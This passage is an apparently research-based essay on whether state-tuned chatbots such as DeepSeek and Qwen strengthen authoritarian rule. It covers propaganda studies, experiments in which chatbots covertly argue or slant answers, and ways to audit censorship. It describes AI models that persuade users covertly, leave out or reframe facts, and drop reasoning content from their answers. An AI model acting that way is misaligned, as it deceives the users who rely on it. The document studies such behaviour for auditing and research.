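In a survey published in 2015, the political scientist Haifeng Huang studied students at a Chinese university who had to take courses in political education. The courses generally did not persuade them, but left them with a stronger belief in the government's capacity for social control. Students with more exposure were also less willing to take part in dissent. The University of California, Merced, where Huang then taught, quotes him as saying that governments do such things "as a signal of their strength". However, students who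 paid more attention to the courses may have differed from the others to begin with.

Huang (2018) followed this with experiments on hard propaganda, his term for crude and heavy-handed messages. People who saw it thought worse of the regime but were also less willing to protest. If both effects last, a government that relies on hard propaganda faces less protest now but loses some of its legitimacy. In Gerschewski's terms, hard propaganda is closer to repression than to legitimation, because it works by making opposition look hopeless.

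Huang and Cruz (2022) conclude in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest* that propaganda may control dissent better by exploiting people's perceptions of others than by changing their own minds. For example, a factory worker may find the evening news absurd but still stay away from a demonstration because she assumes her colleagues believe the news.

A chatbot is badly suited to either mechanism. People who see slogans in a public square know that everybody else has seen them too. A chatbot user can only guess that others receive the same reply, which is a much weaker signal. An answer also has to be recognisable as propaganda before it can display power. R1's paragraph about "sacred territory" might be, but a reframing in neutral language would not, so it has to persuade or mislead the user to have any effect. Huang's other result seems more likely to apply to chatbots.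 An assistant that recites slogans to someone who wanted facts will probably lower that person's opinion of the government, the company or both.

### Propaganda that persuades

Besides hard propaganda, governments produce soft propaganda, which puts the message into television dramas, short videos and other things people might choose to watch. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) showed more than 6,800 people in China clips with nationalist themes from dramas, state-backed social media accounts and news broadcasts. The clips made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreign countries, and some of this hostility was still measurable five to seven days later.

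The clips stirred up anger at a foreign country, which is good evidence that some people believe propaganda. But, at least over a week, they did not improve viewers' opinion of the government's performance or change how willing viewers said they were to protest.

Some researchers doubt that soft propaganda works at all. In the working paper *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu examined seven million posts from 96 state media accounts and found that soft propaganda had increased sharply over a decade. In their two experiments, however, it did not raise people's political knowledge or their emotional attachment to the government. Both teams may be right, since anger is much easier to provoke than attachment. The institute hosting Zhang and Liu's paper took it down in January 2026 but left the abstract up.

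Facts also limit what propaganda can achieve. *Political context and citizen information* (2019), an online experiment in China, found that propaganda had no effect on average internet users. It did persuade well-informed people when real events supported it, on subjects such as the economy and the campaign against corruption. In these cases, knowledge made people easier to persuade because it helped them see that a claim was true.

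*How Propaganda Moderates the Influence of Opinion Leaders on Social Media*, by a different Huang with Wang and Shao (2018), surveyed 1,326 internet users in Beijing and found that popular commentators could shift people's views on policy and get them to share information, provided that the audience did not see them as part of a propaganda campaign. This is one of the more worrying results for chatbots because many people treat an assistant as a neutral tool. Someone who would discount a claim in the *People's Daily* may not discount it in a reply to their own question, though they would if they learned that the state had shaped the reply.

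The analogy between a tuned assistant and soft propaganda in general is looser. People come to both willingly, but a drama has actors, music and a villain, and its measured effects came through anger. A few paragraphs of even-tempered text have none of these.

Propagandists also get into trouble when policy changes. In November and December 2022 the Chinese government abandoned its strict COVID controls, and official messages switched from defending the controls to defending their removal. *Doublespeak* argues that such a reversal weakens soft propaganda because the new arguments contradict the old ones. Hard slogans can cause a different problem. They signal that the central government is committed to a policy, which may encourage citizens to protest against local officials who fail to carry it out. An AI assistant would make a reversal easier to hide. Old newspapers preserve the earlier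 argument, but a company can change a chatbot's answer overnight, and few users will have kept the old one.

### Selling the Chinese model abroad

The largest effects in this literature come from outside China. For *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), Mattingly, Incerti, Ju and colleagues showed real government messages to more than 6,000 people in 19 countries on six continents. According to Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's*, one group watched four videos from China's state broadcaster, a second watched four from American government-funded outlets such as Voice of America, a third watched two of each, and a control group watched nature films. Everyone answered the same questions before and after.

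In an experiment reported by The Diplomat (2024), 16% of the control group preferred the Chinese political model to the American one, compared with 54% of those who had watched Chinese videos. The videos persuaded viewers mainly by presenting the Communist Party as competent at delivering economic growth and political stability. American messages were less persuasive than Chinese ones when the two competed.

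A rise of 38 points from four short videos is a little suspicious. The viewers answered right after watching, had just seen the same questions, and could easily have guessed the videos' purpose. Many of them probably knew little about Chinese politics, and barely formed opinions are easy to change. Outside an experiment, hardly anyone watches four such videos in a row. The study shows that the message can persuade people who receive it, but it doesn't show that China has won over the world.

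Chatbots could reduce that last obstacle. A student in Nairobi who would never watch Chinese state television might ask a Chinese model to compare development policies and get a similar account of growth and competent leadership. So the analogy is good for foreign users with weak prior opinions, but much poorer for people in China, who can compare such claims with their own wages and rents. A written answer may also leave less of an impression than a video.

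### Rulers who need to look competent

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that modern autocrats, whom they call "informational autocrats", hold power by appearing competent. In their account, most citizens cannot observe a leader's competence directly, so they judge it from their standard of living and from what the media tell them. A small educated elite can tell when a ruler is incompetent, so he has to buy its silence or censor it. Open violence is a last resort, because a leader who needs it looks incompetent. Guriev and Treisman support this with data showing that more recent generations of autocrats have killed and imprisoned fewer political opponents, and with speeches in which such leaders talk about economic performance and public services much as democratic politicians do.

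If the theory is right, a tuned assistant would help a ruler most on ordinary subjects, such as hospital waiting times, youth unemployment or the safety of school meals, rather than on the events of 1989. It could also reach the people the theory is about, those who cannot check for themselves.

There are several reasons to be cautious about Guriev and Treisman's theory. King and colleagues found that Chinese censors left up harsh criticism of officials and policies, which is odd for a government that depends on seeming competent. Guriev and Treisman could answer that complaints about a corrupt mayor do the national leadership no harm, and may even help it if it then sacks him. That reply fits the evidence but makes the theory harder to test. Governments also still use fear. Russia has imprisoned people for criticising its invasion of Ukraine, and China detained Uyghurs on a vast scale in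 Xinjiang, so neither government treats open repression as a last resort.

Personal experience is another obstacle to propaganda. Mattingly and Yao's clips could make Chinese viewers angry at foreigners but could not improve their view of their own government's performance. A graduate who has applied for 80 jobs without an interview has firsthand evidence about the economy. A chatbot has a better chance of persuading people about things they cannot see for themselves, such as whether other graduates are doing just as badly.

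## The argument that state-tuned models help keep regimes in power

The claim that state-tuned models help a regime stay in power depends on five premises:

1. Many people take political information from these models.
2. They don't notice the slant, or they notice it and believe the answer anyway.
3. Slanted answers change what people believe or know.
4. Those changes make the regime more secure.
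5. Rival sources do not undo the changes.

The argument fails if any one of these claims is false. For example, a persuasive chatbot does not help a government stay in power if people never ask it about politics.

A model could persuade people that the government is right, keep facts from them, or show them what it is safe to say. Almost all the experiments with AI measure persuasion, so the evidence on the other two effects is mostly indirect.

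### Who asks a chatbot about politics

Many people in China use a state-tuned model without having chosen one. Baidu, the country's most popular search engine, and the social network Weibo have built DeepSeek into their services, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Someone who types a question into a search box may therefore get the official account from a language model. The China Media Project describes chatbots as an emerging source of information for millions of Chinese people.

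Foreign chatbots are harder to reach. Pan and Xu note that China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview by the political scientist Rory Truex, Margaret Roberts compared the situation to the time when there were only a few television channels. A handful of companies now supply answers that people used to gather from many websites, and a government can control those companies more easily than it could all those websites.

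It is much less clear how many of these users ask about politics. Someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets might go months without asking about the government. They may still receive official wording in a school essay or a list of countries, so counting only openly political questions would understate the model's reach. The first premise is probably true in China, but nobody knows how much political information people get from chatbots.

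The best figures on use abroad cover adoption by developers. Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of global downloads in 2025 and American ones for 15.7%, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics*, which adds that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen. Travellers using a booking assistant are unlikely to ask about political topics such as Tibet. These figures show that Chinese models are commercially successful, but they provide very little evidence about where foreigners get their political information.

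### Why censorship has not put customers off

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have proved they can compete on the world market despite censorship. When Baidu presented Ernie Bot in 2023, it showed only pre-recorded sessions, and critics predicted that political restrictions would make Chinese models worse than their Western rivals.

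Adopters choose Chinese models mainly for practical reasons. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, attributes the models' growing use to efficiency, capability and low cost. The Republican chairs of two US House committees reported in November 2026 that American companies were choosing Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

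Political censorship affects few of the tasks that businesses pay for. An early South China Morning Post opinion piece, *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, made this argument about models for industry. Around the same time, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* compared four Chinese chatbots and found a trade-off between content control and good answers to open-ended questions, but judged that quality had remained high.

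Censorship still has a commercial cost, and it can affect answers on unexpected subjects. DeepSeek, for example, failed to give travel advice about the Great Wall. Roberts told Truex that it also refused some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. That would matter a great deal to a law firm, but a company using the model for help with code might never notice.

Distrust of China may hurt these developers more than the refusals do. The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure because of security concerns, which a Chinese company couldn't remove just by letting its model discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

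### Do users notice the slant?

People have to recognise a slanted answer before they can allow for it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). Each discussed political topics with a version of GPT-3.5 that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Afterwards, 54% of those who had used a biased version said it was biased.

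Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people from it. Those who noticed changed their views about as much as those who didn't. But only about 50 people from each party noticed, so the experiment could easily have been too small to detect a moderate difference. Those who noticed may also have differed from the others in ways that affected how easily they changed their minds.

People find false claims even harder to spot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 19,000 text conversations in which an AI or a human tried to change someone's mind. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the listener felt the other side had lied (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relation).

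Warning people about a model makes it less persuasive in some cases. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and telling them this beforehand did not detectably weaken the effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran an experiment with 2,144 Americans on economic misconceptions. Before some participants discussed one with ChatGPT, the researchers showed them a short message saying the model was biased against their party. This warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and people argued back more.

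The difference may be that the second warning gave people a reason to see the model as an opponent. A Chinese user who supports the government would have no such reason to distrust a pro-government answer. Even among the Americans, nearly three quarters of the effect remained. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that teaching people about AI more generally may also help.

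Pan expects users to find quieter censorship harder to recognise. A deleted post leaves a gap, but a chatbot nearly always replies, even if only with an apology, an excuse or a false statement. Pan and Xu argue that these replies make the suppression less obvious and could shape people's views without their knowledge. They tested models, not users, so this is a prediction, though Fisher and colleagues' results make it more plausible.

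Truex is more confident that Chinese readers can correct for propaganda. In an unpublished study of how people read the *People's Daily*, he got the impression that they knew it was propaganda and could adjust for its bias. But nothing identifies a chatbot's answer as propaganda. Readers can also treat an official growth figure as too high, but they cannot correct for an omission they don't notice, such as the name of an imprisoned journalist they have never heard of.

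### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the everyday use of a slanted assistant. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

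Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. On a finer scale of attitudes, the gap was smaller but still large, at 0.034 standard deviations against 0.36. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political debate.

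This is a serious problem for the third premise. The persuasion was covert, it lasted two months, and people used the chatbot for their own purposes, as they would use DeepSeek. A state-tuned model, however, covers every sensitive subject instead of one policy, can run for years, and often reinforces what people have heard at school instead of opposing their views. Still, anyone who claims that such a model persuades the public has to explain why its effect would be much larger than 1 point.

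Open persuasion is powerful while people are paying attention. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems argue for policy positions in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI moved people's views by about 14 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic. It beat elite debaters, some of them world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

The AI's advantage came from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the best debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A government's chatbot could therefore persuade users by giving them many dubious statistics, but only if they kept reading.

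These effects fade. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A government can repeat its message, though, if people keep asking the model questions.

Covert slant produced larger effects in Fisher and colleagues' experiment. When Democrats planned a city budget with the conservative model, they cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model moved money the other way. The effect was less consistent in a second task on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, where the liberal model sometimes had no more effect than the neutral one.

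Exposure probably explains the contrast with Velez and colleagues' result. Fisher and colleagues chose the topics, required at least three exchanges with the model and measured opinions straight afterwards, whereas Velez and colleagues waited for the topic to come up. Most people also know little about covenant marriage, and about four in five of the first questions were simply requests to explain it. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar event is in a similar position, so slant could matter more there than in a debate over taxes.

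A model's influence also depends on how strongly it argues. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's views when told to argue a side, but that their ordinary informational answers had no detectable effect. A Chinese model that calls Taiwan "inalienable" is arguing a side, whether or not the user asked it to. A mildly favourable description of a hospital reform probably has much less effect on people's views.

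A chatbot might help an autocracy even if it never wins anyone over. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident when the AI supported their views. If this also applies in China, a tuned assistant would be better at making critics doubt their views than at making supporters more loyal, and that doubt may be enough for a regime that needs only passive acceptance.

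### Facts that never arrive

Small persuasion effects don't show that withholding facts is harmless. Suppose 1,000 students ask a chatbot what happened in Beijing in June 1989, and 900 of them have never heard of the killings. The chatbot refuses to answer. Surveys before and after would find no change of opinion, since those 900 had no opinion on the killings and still have none. But an honest answer would have told them what happened, and the refusal kept them from learning it.

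Velez and colleagues rightly compared their covert chatbot with an unmodified one. But their chatbot made arguments without withholding facts, and the published result is about attitudes to a policy. A chatbot that never mentions an event could keep its users ignorant of it even if their attitudes didn't change for eight weeks.

*Just the Facts* gives an indirect reason to think that leaving facts out of a model's answers matters. The study tested different versions of an AI that discussed conspiracy theories. A version that supplied only relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points on average, about as much as the standard version. A version told to persuade without evidence did much worse. If facts change minds this effectively, a government has good reason to keep inconvenient ones out of a model's answers. This is a long extrapolation,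 though, because learning of a hidden massacre is different from giving up a conspiracy theory.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. When a state-tuned model omits information, the user has nothing to inspect, so the experiments that suggest AI persuasion is weak outside the laboratory don't measure the effect of such omissions.

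Ignorance also supports the argument only if the chatbot caused it. A student who learned nothing about 1989 from school, television or family was already ignorant of it before using DeepSeek, and the chatbot only failed to change that. This may be enough for the regime, and that explains why a censor would worry about a new source of answers even if people seldom asked it about politics.

### Learning what is safe to say

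People can also learn from a tuned model what is safe to say, without changing their beliefs. For example, a teacher in Chengdu preparing a lesson on recent history might suggest some discussion topics to an assistant and ask it for a list of five. If the assistant leaves out one of her suggestions and rewords another in party language, she learns which topic to avoid and which phrase is unlikely to get her into trouble, even if she already knows what happened.

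This can work in a private chat, unlike propaganda meant as a show of strength, because the teacher only has to judge her own risk. People who ask for help with writing are the most likely to be affected, because they leave with wording they can use.

None of the persuasion experiments measured this effect. They asked people what they thought, but the teacher's opinion may not have changed. A suitable experiment would have people draft a public post with either a tuned or an untuned assistant, then compare what they were willing to publish. For now, the effect is plausible but has little direct evidence.

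A government also faces a trade-off, because a model that openly refuses to discuss a subject draws attention to it, while one that quietly omits the subject doesn't teach users that it is off limits. Reframing the subject partly avoids this problem, since it can satisfy users who don't know the facts and give those who do a safe way to write about them.

### From changed minds to a safer regime

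A chatbot may change people's opinions without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to an AI increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes did not predict effects on action. The usual surveys of attitudes are therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot would keep people away from a protest. Autocracies also care mostly about preventing action, and it is hard to observe actions that people don't take.

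A shift of one percentage point in opinion could matter in a close election. Among 100 million users, that would be a million people. But they would be scattered across the country, would agree with the government on only one policy, and might change their minds again within months, so it is hard to see how the shift would save a government from a mass uprising.

Withholding information during a crisis is a more plausible way for a chatbot to protect a regime. The China Media Project reports that censors quickly removed videos and comments about one August protest from social media, and that Weibo was refusing searches about it by 5 August. Chatbots were becoming part of the same censorship system. The government may need them to withhold news of a protest from people in neighbouring towns for only a few days, and an eight-week average would barely show the effect.

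This fits the older finding that Chinese censors concentrate on events that could bring crowds together. The effect would be limited in the town where a protest happens, because people there hear about it from neighbours, group chats and the noise outside, and few would ask a chatbot first. It would be greater on people further away, who might otherwise have organised something similar.

Censored AI could also weaken a regime. In the Truex interview, Roberts described the political scientist Eddie Yang's argument about models governments use to find sensitive posts. People who censor themselves leave few examples of open dissent for such a model to learn from. When they start speaking freely in a crisis, the model may not detect the posts it is supposed to remove.

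Citizens can also use the models. Roberts suggested that AI could search government documents for signs of corruption, doing some of the work of the civic organisations that the Chinese state has suppressed. A tuned assistant might refuse to write a pamphlet against the party but still be quite good at finding irregularities in a county's road contracts.

### Whether other sources undo the effect

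People can recover from false beliefs that a chatbot has given them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models told to promote a theory increased belief in it, and the people they misled trusted AI more afterwards than people whom a model had argued out of a theory. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief. The misled participants also did little to spread the theory when asked to write mock social media posts.

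Users in China often won't see the correction. Someone who doubts DeepSeek's answer and checks it on Baidu may get another answer from DeepSeek. Other domestic chatbots follow the same rules, and foreign ones take some effort to reach. The fifth premise is therefore strong for people in China who rely on domestic services, and weaker for those who use VPNs or have relatives abroad.

Omissions are harder to correct than falsehoods wherever the user lives. The experiment with students in Beijing suggests that better access to uncensored news would not solve this problem on its own.

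People outside China can easily get a second opinion from an American model. American models have inherited some slant too, as Zuckerman points out in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, but they seldom refuse questions about Chinese politics, so they can still supply many of the facts that Chinese models omit.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept that the models are censored and still deny that the censorship helps the regime much. Well-informed users learn little from testing DeepSeek on Tiananmen, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. People who have never heard of Tiananmen seldom think to ask about it. That leaves a small group of people who have heard of it but don't know enough to recognise a bad answer.

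The Chinese public also already gets plenty of propaganda. A person who has sat through years of political education and evening news is unlikely to change their mind because a chatbot repeats the same phrases. Pan told Truex that China had mass surveillance and extensive information control long before generative AI, and that AI does not automatically give the powerful more control. She also doubts that persuasion found in experiments will carry over to daily life, where many sources compete for people's limited attention.

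Evidence from outside the laboratory supports her doubts. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs that AI had moved voters in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. When one campaign had chatbots send text messages to voters, only 1.7% replied. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations covered five of them, and none had gained a real audience.

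Finally, the market could limit the propaganda, because a model that people distrust is bad for business. Users who catch an assistant lying about politics may also doubt its medical advice, and companies that want to sell abroad have a reason to keep the tuning light.

This is a strong case against the idea that chatbots convert people to the party's views, but a weaker one against the other two effects. Campaign texts and fake accounts fail mainly because nobody asked for them, whereas people choose to consult an assistant. The saturation argument also supports the view that tuning helps the regime. Where every newspaper and television channel carries the official line, an honest assistant would be a conspicuous exception. Tuning prevents that exception, so it spares the regime a loss even if it adds nothing new.

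The commercial argument is weakest inside China, where nobody loses many customers to a freer competitor because the state keeps the freer competitors out.

The small group of people who know enough to ask could grow. Children who have grown up using chatbots may ask them about a date in a novel or a remark by a grandparent, without meaning to test the censors. A missing fact matters most to these users. There is no good count of such questions, so sceptics could still be right that they are too rare to matter.

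### Audiences abroad

Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that as other countries adopt Chinese models, the controls built into them can spread at scale and entrench accounts that Beijing favours. The claim about spread is well founded, since downloaded models keep their tuning. Whether they entrench those accounts depends on how people use them. People who use a model to write code or sort invoices will rarely encounter its account of Xinjiang.

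Foreigners who do ask about China may be easier to influence than people who live there, because many know little about its politics. In that respect they resemble the Americans who asked a slanted model to explain covenant marriage. But foreign users can easily consult other sources, and a quick search will disprove a false claim about a well-known event.

Foreign opinion is linked much less directly to the regime's survival. If a shopkeeper in São Paulo comes to admire the Chinese Communist Party, that does not directly change how many people protest in Beijing. His opinion helps the party only if it makes his own government less willing to criticise China, or if the party can use its popularity abroad to impress people at home. The AI experiments have not tested either effect.

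Chinese speakers who have emigrated are a more important audience. They have relatives in China, can pass on news that censors have removed there, and sometimes organise against the government from abroad. If a state-tuned assistant leaves them with the same gaps in their knowledge as people on the mainland, their freedom to read uncensored news does less harm to the regime. American models are also least reliable as a check for this group, because their answers favour the Chinese government more when the question is in Chinese.

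## How state-directed tuning can be detected

An auditor who suspects that a government has shaped a model's answers has to show that the answers differ from some comparison, that the difference favours the government, and that tuning caused it. Refusing more questions about Beijing than about Paris is a difference, but it doesn't necessarily favour the Chinese government. If a model praises Beijing, its answers have a political slant, but it may have absorbed that slant from its training text.

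### Changing one thing at a time

Most audits use matched pairs of prompts that differ only in the feature being tested, which is often the country. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) matched 32 questions on subjects sensitive in China with parallels from elsewhere. It paired Tiananmen with the 1970 Kent State shootings, in which the Ohio National Guard killed four students, and Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans. Google's Gemini answered all 64 questions neutrally, so nothing in the wording forces a model to refuse.

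Frank also varied how hostile the questions were, which helps to show why a model refuses. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative prompts, such as one calling Xi Jinping a dictator. Chinese models also refused plain questions about what happened in Tiananmen Square. General training against inflammatory requests could explain Phi-4's behaviour, but it does not explain well why a model would refuse to describe a historical event.

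No two events match perfectly. The Chinese army killed far more people in 1989 than the National Guard did at Kent State, so a fair account of Tiananmen should be harsher. A pair can also differ in more ways than the auditor intended. Qiu and colleagues asked DeepSeek's R1 to comment on each sensitive topic as a social issue "in China", but left out that phrase for their 20 harmless topics, none of which concerned China. Any difference in R1's responses could therefore come from the topic's sensitivity or from the mention of China. Harmless Chinese topics, such as a new railway line in Sichuan, would have made a better control.

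Changing the country in a question can also show what triggers a slant. When CEIAS asked about Australia, it received party slogans about China, which are unlikely to have come from ordinary writing about Australia.

Other pairs ask about the same subject in different languages. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The model can evidently give answers that follow the official line less closely, but the gap alone isn't enough to establish why its answers differ in Chinese. Waight and colleagues found that American models, which have no Chinese mandate to satisfy, also favour Beijing more in Chinese.

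An auditor therefore needs to compare models from different countries as well as answers in different languages. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) does both, using the 36,000 writing requests described earlier. On issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, the language of the request affected bias more than the model's origin did. Origin was the better predictor of bias on American governance and foreign policy. Pan and Xu had found that origin mattered more than language for questions about China, but they mainly counted refusals. Both results can be right, because a model may answer in two languages but show a different bias in each.

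Comparing two versions of a model from the same developer can provide better evidence of the cause. Global Voices quotes Alex Colville of the China Media Project, who found that the original R1 described China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea in detail, with a subtle lean toward the official position. An update released a few months later gave less detail and defended Beijing's position much more emphatically. Chinese writing on the subject is unlikely to have changed that much in that time, so new tuning is a more plausible explanation than slant inherited from the training data. But the comparison covers only one question, and the update also changed other things about the model.

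Auditors also have to record exactly which version they tested, because "DeepSeek R1" could mean the full model or a version built on Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that a Llama version produced far fewer falsehoods than the full R1. The Qwen versions may be more restrictive than the full model, since Qiu and colleagues note that an earlier study found much more censorship in them on similar topics.

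### How many questions are enough

Suppose an auditor compares a model's answers about the Chinese government with its answers about another government, and the answer about China is more favourable in 6 of 8 pairs, or 75%. If the model treated both governments alike, each pair would be like a coin toss, with an expected share of 50%. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result from the expected value, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) for n pairs, or about 18 percentage points for 8 pairs. The result is only 25 points from 50%, and a fair coin lands heads at least six times in eight tosses about one time in seven.

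With 144 pairs, the standard error falls to about 4 points, which puts the same 75% six standard errors from an even split. Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred million audits.

That calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor wrote 12 versions of each question about 12 events, the 144 pairs would contain less information, because a model that describes the government favorably in one question about an event will probably do so in the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per event and ρ is the correlation between results for the same event. With m = 12 and ρ = 0.5, the 144 pairs provide about as much information as 22 independent ones, and the standard error rises to almost 11 points. Similarly, repeating one question 100 times gives a precise measure of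 how the model answers that question but shows little about how it answers others.

Frank's screening of 46 models shows the danger of small samples. He first used 8 prompts with their parallels, then 32. The scores below are the difference, in percentage points, between a model's censorship rates on the Chinese subjects and on the parallels.

| Model | 8 prompts | 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | +88 | +9 |
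| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu's Ernie | −50 | +74 |

With 8 prompts, a single changed answer moves the score by 12.5 points. Frank attributes most of the early effects to noise, but chance is unlikely to explain all of Kimi's fall. If its true gap were about 9 points, a random set of 8 questions would almost never produce a gap of 88. The first set was probably unrepresentative, or the service behaved differently on the second run. Either would be a reason to distrust a small test, even one that shows a very large gap.

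Of the 38 models with usable results, 29 treated the two sets of subjects about equally in the larger test. Four had gaps of more than 20 points, including Amazon's Nova at 38, so a large gap is not enough to identify a Chinese mandate. An auditor who screens 38 models should also expect about two to show a statistically significant gap at the 5% level by chance, even if none is biased.

Finding no refusals can be just as misleading. If a model refuses none of 32 questions, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 9%, because a model with that rate would answer all 32 about one time in twenty. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 questions without a refusal, and even that test would not measure reframing.

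Frank tested Alibaba's Qwen models by asking each one 16 pointed questions in Chinese. Gemini then scored the answers that weren't refusals from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average propaganda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
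| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

An audit that counted only refusals would rate the newest models as the most open, although their answers were the most one-sided. The size of the drop in refusals is uncertain, because a model that refuses none of 16 questions could still have a true refusal rate of up to 17%, and two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short canned scripts that could be counted as refusals. But Yang and colleagues also found that reframing replaced refusals in Qwen's image models, which makes the trend more credible.

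### People and machines as judges

An audit with thousands of answers usually relies on an AI judge, which can also be biased. In Frank's comparison of three AI judges with a human on 96 answers, the AI judges misclassified incomplete answers as political evasion. The human classified 16% of the answers as evasive in the Communist Party's favour, compared with 32% for Claude Haiku and 45% for Gemini. Of the 43 answers Gemini flagged, the human agreed on only 14. About half of the others were partly factual, and six were accurate.

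Gemini also produced the propaganda scores for the Qwen models. Frank accepts that this may have inflated the scores and treats them as rankings, not precise measurements. The basic finding about propaganda has better support, because human reviewers found propaganda in 94% of the 32 Chinese-language answers they read from Qwen2.5-7B. They found none in the answers from GLM-4-9B, another Chinese model, and 88% of those answers were accurate.

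AI judges can also undercount. Those tested by Yang and colleagues missed more than half of the reframed answers that most human experts had identified. An auditor therefore can't apply one study's correction to another, since halving the AI judges' counts would have improved Frank's estimate but made Yang's worse.

It is safer for people to mark a random sample from each audit, including answers the AI judge did not flag. If they confirm a third of the flagged answers, as in Frank's comparison, a reported rate of 45% falls to about 15%, plus any cases the judge missed. But human raters also disagree with each other. A second rater chose the same category as the first, out of eight, for only about 80% of Frank's answers. They disagreed most over whether an answer was partly factual or generic.

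A judge who knows which model wrote an answer, or in what language, may find bias because they expect it. Translating all the answers into one language first, as Waight and colleagues did, helps to prevent this. Some AI judges also refuse to classify answers about Chinese politics, and Frank found that these refusals varied between model versions from the same company. If an auditor ignores the refusals, the most sensitive answers may drop out of the results.

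### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

If a model mentions a fact in its written reasoning but omits it from its answer, missing information doesn't explain the omission. Comparing the reasoning with the answer therefore helps establish the cause, but the comparison still needs a good control. In Qiu and colleagues' audit, R1's answers dropped all the keywords in its reasoning on 11% of the sensitive topics and on none of the 20 harmless ones. But if the true rate for harmless topics were also 11%, there would be about a one in ten chance of finding no cases among 20. A finer measure, the share of keywords that carried over from the reasoning into the answer, showed a statistically significant difference between sensitive and harmless topics.

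Missing reasoning can also point to censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 replies from a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, half of them refusals. The model had skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the replies without reasoning were refusals. Others were short answers to harmless questions, or longer answers that followed the party's position. When made to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, the model refused only three. Missing reasoning is therefore a reason to examine a reply more closely, but it does not prove censorship, and skipping the reasoning seems to do little to cause refusals.

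A developer can also tune the model's reasoning. If the official account appears in both the reasoning and the answer, comparing the two does not reveal the tuning. This comparison requires access to the reasoning, which some companies hide or summarise.

### Looking inside a model

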